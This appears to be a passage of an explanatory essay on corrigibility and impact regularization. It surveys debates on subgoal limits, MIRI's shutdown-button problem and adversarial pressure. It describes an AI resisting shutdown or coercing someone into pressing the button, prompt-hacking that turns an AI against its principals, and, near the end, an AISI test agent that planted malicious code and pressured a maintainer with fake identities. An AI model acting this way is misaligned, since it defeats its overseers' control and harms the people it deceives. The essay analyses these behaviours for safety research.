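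The limit also loosens as the agent learns. Dearnaley makes exceptions for cautious experiments and desperate gambles, and an agent can use experiments to extend its models. He considers this an advantage for a value learner. When it approached the edge of what it knew about human preferences, it would have a reason to do alignment research or survey people about what they want, and he thinks this might slow the growth of AI capabilities. An agent indifferent to people would study them only as far as they affected its plans. As it learned more, it could predict the results of larger changes, so it would become less cautious as it became more capable.

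An agent could also change the world to fit its model. Farmers do something like this when they replace a meadow with a single crop, which makes the field easier to understand and manage.

### Paving over the world

As an extreme case, one commenter objected that paving over the world might count as elegant. They thought an agent would avoid this only if it cared about the whole timeline, not just the state of its surroundings at some future moment.

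Suppose an agent wants to be able to move goods across a region in 2050. If only the state of the region in 2050 matters, a paved plain is ideal. The demolition could go many ways, but they would all end in the same plain, so the agent wouldn't need to predict which one would happen. If the years before 2050 matter too, the agent also has to reason about floods, lost farms and displaced people, the kind of thing the commenter called permanent scars on the timeline. Reasoning through them in advance might be harder than staying close to the status quo or finding ways to maintain it.

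The commenter predicted from this that models trained on human text would be more likely to prefer a low impact than agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning or designed from decision theory. The models would only need to pick up the human habit of thinking in terms of timelines and of what might have happened otherwise, without adopting human values. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for the prediction. Language-model agents do make unauthorized changes in office tasks, so training on human text is not enough to prevent side effects, but agents trained without it might do worse.

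tailcalled answered that paving over everything was partly an illustration of why natural impact regularization is not the same as safety. The commenter replied that elegance takes different forms for different minds, and that paving is elegant only to a mind that cares about the world at a single point in time. tailcalled disagreed, arguing that paving would still be selected for even if the agent cared about the arc of history. The scars were a real problem, but it wasn't clear that they were enough to prevent it.

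Limited bandwidth makes paving more attractive. An agent needs little information to pave over everything, since it doesn't have to know what was there before. Afterward, it needs much less information to control what remains than it would have needed to control the original world.

The scars also add to an agent's planning only once, while a simpler world makes planning easier for as long as the agent goes on making plans. Suppose the upheaval requires 50 units of extra planning and the paved world saves 1 unit a year. An agent that looks 20 years ahead leaves the world alone, but one that looks 200 years ahead paves it, even though both care about the whole timeline. An agent that regarded the scars as bad in themselves might still refuse, but its restraint would then come from its values, and natural impact regularization was supposed to work without relying on those.

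## Subgoals in a shared kitchen and in a war

An agent that paves over the world wrecks other people's plans but not its own. In January 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a way to make an AI avoid wrecking other people's plans too. They argued that subgoals carry implicit limits on damage, that many goals share these limits, and that an AI with only such goals might be corrigible.

### The cake and the restaurant

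*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* begins with someone whose only terminal goal is to bake one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, it doesn't matter to the baker if the oven melts or the leftover eggs end up on the floor. But the baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some is an instrumental goal. If the baker smashes the eggs while rushing to the supermarket, there will be no cake, so the trip has to leave the eggs, milk and oven intact. This is close to tailcalled's point about the Rubik's Cube.

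In the essay's next example, the chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and the cake is one customer's order. Since the chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, it makes sense to look after any tool or ingredient that some future dish might need. The chef has to protect more than a cube solver does, because the solver knows which pieces its later steps depend on and can scramble the others.

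The restaurant also has other chefs, so someone who uses half the eggs should put the rest where the others will look for them, or say where they are. This gives each chef a reason to be predictable and to keep the work visible. tailcalled's post has no counterpart to this, because the cube solver works alone and has nobody to inform.

Instrumental convergence looks less threatening in this kitchen. Nearly every dish requires clean plates, counter space and money. A chef whose terminal goal was a single cake might take all of these resources at the start, but a chef who serves the restaurant leaves them free for the others and wipes down a counter when that is easy. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this behavior needs no "special sauce", because it is part of having an instrumental goal.

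### From shared limits to corrigibility

So far the chefs are considerate only toward one another. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. To extend this consideration to outsiders, they suppose that plates, counter space and money are the only things nearly everyone in the restaurant needs. A chef who protects those will mostly stay out of everyone's way, without having to know what anyone is trying to do. In the wider world, an agent would keep track of whatever most goals require and avoid making it harder to get.

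They then suggest dropping the terminal goal. A general-purpose mind has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so perhaps its top-level goals could be of the same kind. Such an AI would try not to obstruct people and would behave in ways they could predict and ask about. This would be a route to corrigibility, whereas tailcalled's post offered only a limit on side effects.

Wentworth and Lorell like the idea that every part of corrigibility might follow from one concept. Nayebi's design instead ranks separate objectives, and he criticizes training methods that combine all norms into one learned score. With a single score, nothing guarantees that obeying the off-switch will outweigh the task when the two conflict. The kitchen argument has no ranking either, so the shared limits would have to be strong enough to settle such conflicts by themselves.

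The essay doesn't specify the limits. It proposes that researchers take a class of optimization problems, split them into subproblems, write out the constraints each implies, and look for recurring patterns. It also suggests training a system to work alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks. It reports no results from either approach.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reprints material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that capable planning works against corrigibility. An AI that is good at getting around obstacles will also be good at getting around its programmers' restrictions. MIRI's main example is a button that should switch an AI from one utility function, U₁, to another, U₂. Under U₁ the AI follows instructions, and under U₂ it shuts down cleanly. An AI that pursues U₁ has a reason to keep people away from the button. A programmer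 might try to remove that reason by combining the two:

V = U₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and U₂ if somebody has

But the AI will now prefer whichever state has the higher expected score. Suppose it expects 10 points under U₁ and 7 under U₂. It will then try to stop anyone from pressing the button. If a setback lowers its expected score under U₁ to 5, it will press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. The programmer can rescale the two functions to make the expected scores equal, but they stay equal only until the AI's prospects change.

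Both arguments could be right about different parts of a mind. A subgoal should give way when the larger plan requires it, which is a kind of corrigibility toward the plan. MIRI's argument concerns the terminal goal, which has nothing above it to give way to. Wentworth and Lorell want to remove that goal, and it isn't clear what would then direct the agent. One commenter pictured goals as points on a graph, with an arrow from each goal to the goals it serves. Terminal goals have no arrows leading out of them. A finite graph without terminal goals must contain a loop, so an agent might want A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. The commenter wasn't sure the idea had any merit.

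### Insiders and outsiders

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, objected that the chefs all share a goal. Agents who know they share a goal will want to coordinate and keep their actions legible anyway, but the essay gives no such reason for being considerate to outsiders. Harms expected an agent with only convergent instrumental goals to be fairly easy to build and to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He asked why such an agent, if it had money in its pocket, would let anyone else spend it. He also noted that the restaurant has no owner to steer the chefs, which matters in his own work because he thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. In his introduction to an interview with Harms, Wilbin describes such an AI as one that defers entirely to its human operators and has no views about how the world ought to be.

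Wentworth replied that Harms was thinking about agents, while the essay was about goals. He pictured each instrumental goal as an optimization problem with constraints attached. In symbols, it might look like this:

maximize f(x) subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0

Here x is a plan, f measures success at the subgoal, such as getting cocoa, and each g is a limit, such as leaving the eggs intact. The function f changes from one subgoal to the next, but Wentworth hopes that roughly the same g's recur even when the terminal goals are very different. A designer could then keep the g's and drop the terminal goal. An agent with these constraints might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but it would avoid interfering with other plans and would make what it built easy for others to use.

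Harms liked the idea, which was new to him, but thought constraints are usually either brittle or crippling. For example, he expects a corrigible agent to try to keep its actions reversible, but he saw no way to turn this into a constraint that allows normal activity and can't be gamed. A strict rule would stop the chef from cooking, since cracking an egg is irreversible, and a looser rule needs exceptions that a clever agent can exploit. Harms would rather give the agent a rough sense of how reversible things normally are, and have it check with its principal, the person it answers to, when it might be going too far. An agent made only of constraints may have no principal to ask. He guessed that a naive version would end up effectively paralyzed, as an agent with a designed impact penalty does when λ is too high.

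Another commenter suggested using prices instead of hard limits. An AI that ran many robots could not plan all their movements together, but it could set up an imaginary market with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and even pollution. The table illustrates this with an invented kitchen that has three hours of oven time, showing the value of each additional hour to two dishes.

| Oven time | Value to the cake | Value to the roast |
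|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10 | 8 |
| Second hour | 4 | 6 |
| Third hour | 1 | 2 |

If the cake chef takes all three hours, the kitchen gets 15 points. If each hour costs 5 points, the cake chef takes one and the roast chef takes two, and the kitchen gets 24 points, the most possible. Neither chef has to know anything about the other's dish. Like an impact penalty, the price is a charge on the agent's actions, but it depends on what the hour is worth to someone else, not on how much the world changes.

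Wentworth said he didn't particularly expect hard constraints to appear and had used them mainly to illustrate the idea. In market terms, he thought many different top-level goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up property rights, and that a corrigible system would respect those.

A market of this kind can fail to settle. One participant noted that the underlying theorem assumes each buyer's demand doesn't depend on what others own, which is false for luxury handbags and social networks. Some harms are also hard to price. If a civilization reacts to an AI in complex and chaotic ways, the AI may find it easier to be overly cautious than to calculate the harm from a damaged reputation.

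Prices also protect only those whose needs affect the market. One commenter recalled camping with friends who played loud dance music in the middle of the night and saw no harm in it, because there was nobody else for hundreds of meters. The commenter was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees, and concluded that an agent probably still needs some reason to care about those around it. Someone conceded in reply that the chefs' limits do little to keep a kitchen livable for cockroaches, but suggested that designers might be able to specify an AI's goals much less precisely than otherwise. Clean plates are useful to anyone who cooks, but an AI has no use of its own for breathable air, so much depends on whether a powerful AI's plans would need the conditions that people need.

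Even among the chefs, the limits are looser than the essay implies. One commenter pointed out that a head chef may close the restaurant to renovate it, which serves the goal all the chefs share even though the others can't cook or earn anything in the meantime. Another suspected that subgoals seem to cause little disruption only because a higher goal usually produces several of them, and none is important enough to override the rest.

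### An agent that can overpower the others

The limits might also disappear once an agent no longer needs anyone. A commenter argued that the reasoning fails once any agent has something like a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to defeat all the others), because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. A chef normally has a reason not to hoard the plates, since he will need the other chefs tomorrow, but a chef who could do every job in the restaurant and ignore all complaints would have no reason to leave plates for the others.

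This objection is strongest against restraint that arises by default. An AI that treated the shared limits as its own top-level aim, as Wentworth and Lorell propose, would still have a reason to respect them after it became more powerful than everyone else. But its designers would first have to give it that aim and make sure the aim lasted, work that the natural limit in tailcalled's post was supposed to make unnecessary.

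### tailcalled's verdict on adversaries

In the comments on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, tailcalled argued that the subgoal argument answers the worry about mesa-optimizers but doesn't make AI safe. tailcalled agreed that mesa-optimizers exist to varying degrees, but said they generally try not to get too involved with other things. One reason tailcalled gave was that models learn by imitation and pick up the human habit of combining strategies in a reasonable way.

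On safety, tailcalled said that the argument "completely breaks down" in law enforcement or warfare. When there are adversaries, every subgoal has to withstand them. Chefs in a friendly kitchen put the eggs back on a shelf where anyone can find them, but if someone is trying to ruin the restaurant, the chefs have to lock up the eggs, test the flour for poison and search the delivery driver.

A commenter objected that an agent that plans against an opponent still needs its plans to work, so it should avoid side effects for the usual reasons. tailcalled replied with examples of conflict causing large side effects. The world wars wrecked Europe, and the nuclear arms race put humanity's existence at risk even though the feared destruction never came. States and large bureaucracies probably exist mainly because of raids on farms. Even the immune system puts the body under a lot of stress when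 it fights an infection.

tailcalled's explanation for the damage was that weapons do not discriminate. A bomb sends out a shockwave that destroys Nazi structures along with everything else nearby. tailcalled considered this almost the same thing as the alignment problem, since people have many powerful ways to influence the world that do not distinguish good from bad. It also weakens the post's case for precise control. A key opens a door without damaging it, but an enemy can change the lock, and explosives work on any lock.

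Opponents also drain resources. An agent that expects this has reasons to take more from elsewhere, trust less of what it hears, win as quickly as possible and become harder to predict. For example, a courier might have a choice of two roads when an enemy can watch only one. If the courier always takes the same road, the enemy will eventually stop every delivery. Tossing a coin each time gets half the deliveries through, but then the courier's friends don't know where to wait either. An agent in a conflict also tends to assume that any inconvenience is deliberate, and tailcalled noted that this assumption makes enemies.

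Conflict also makes it harder for an agent to accept shutdown. In tailcalled's version of the standard theorem, an agent either fails to achieve its goals in some environments or stops the people who want to shut it down. A corrigible agent has to choose to fail in the environments where someone is trying to switch it off. This is easy for an agent without adversaries but harder for a weapon, because its enemies on the battlefield are also trying to switch it off.

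One commenter agreed about war and policing but hoped to apply the argument to alignment research. That work faces much less opposition, so the commenter thought people might let highly capable AIs do it for a long time without fearing a takeover. tailcalled replied that AIs can already write a lot of text on alignment and moral philosophy without taking over the world, but that people would have to involve an AI in human conflicts to learn how it can handle them well. The commenter thought most conflicts could be set aside, because the traditional problem is to align an AI to a single person. tailcalled answered that developing AGI for one person generally makes no economic sense, and that its developers have no clear or coherent wishes about how it should treat most other people.

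Someone else proposed using AI to design systems of governance that would help humanity avoid a race to superintelligence. tailcalled pointed out that governance needs law enforcement and defense, which again involve adversaries. Another reply was that there are so many historical records of conflicts that an AI could learn to handle them without taking part. An AI could learn a great deal from these records, but a live opponent can study them too and do something new.

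The hope for alignment research is reasonable, because the subgoal argument works best for tasks that nobody wants to sabotage, and many research tasks are like that. But tailcalled answers that people will also want AI for tasks that someone does want to sabotage.

### Easy to predict, easy to exploit

tailcalled made a similar argument about homeostatic agents, which only keep certain quantities in balance. Such an agent has several drives, like thirst, that switch on when something runs low and off again when there is enough. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a user said they would much rather work with an agent like this than with one that pursued a single goal without limit. It might betray an ally who stood between it and water, but the ally could see that coming. An unlimited maximizer might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner for a tiny gain.

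tailcalled objected that homeostatic agents are easy to exploit. An opponent can tamper with the quantities they maintain, or with the signals they use to measure them, much as someone can keep a house cold by holding a candle under the thermostat. tailcalled thought these agents work well as tools under someone's full control, but not for keeping order or winning a war. The user answered that an opponent can also exploit a maximizer whose model of the world has a gap. tailcalled replied that the real difference was between bounded and unbounded agents. If people can predict an agent because it responds only to certain situations, an enemy can list its weaknesses.

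tailcalled expected conflict to push developers toward less bounded designs. Instead of asking why a coding assistant would turn evil, tailcalled suggested asking about a bot that protects someone's social circle from propaganda and spies. If it does too little, the person ends up following whichever organization is best at manipulation. If it does too much, the person becomes as paranoid about outsiders as a cult member. A government agency that used such a bot aggressively might get rid of its adversaries and create a totalitarian society in the process. tailcalled noted that this kind of bot did not exist yet.

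In another discussion, tailcalled said that a general way to make an AI corrigible is to make it eager to follow anything that looks like an instruction. This makes it harder for the AI to resist prompt-hacking, in which an attacker plants instructions for the AI to find. A scam website could mislead an AI that handles money, and an enemy might persuade a military drone to attack the country that sent it.

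Knight Lee, another participant, expected this problem to shrink as AI improves. He argued that a smarter AI understands the difference between its creators and a random person on the street, and that a human soldier can obey a commander and not the enemy even in very complex situations. Lee worried more that an AI would not want to be corrigible, though he was highly uncertain about all of this. tailcalled replied that telling creators from strangers handles the easiest cases, but a motivated adversary will look for the hard ones.

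tailcalled also doubted the comparison with a soldier, who depends on an army for supplies and intelligence and answers to a commander who may be at least as capable. An advanced AI might not depend on its overseers in this way. tailcalled asked for one example of a person who chooses to be corrigible to someone with much less expertise, on whom they do not depend. The suggestions included a good parent who listens to a child's dreams. But a parent who listens to a child can still overrule the child, and a corrigible AI would have to let its overseers overrule it.

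In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, showed how an agent can treat a person who stands in its way. The institute was testing the hacking skills of AI models with their safety filters turned off. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by agents in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* adds the institute's caveat that its design choices for the evaluation had encouraged the behavior. The institute was not testing tailcalled's argument, but the case illustrates the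 gap in it. The agent's plan required the maintainer's approval but gave the agent no reason to care what happened to the maintainer or the project afterward.
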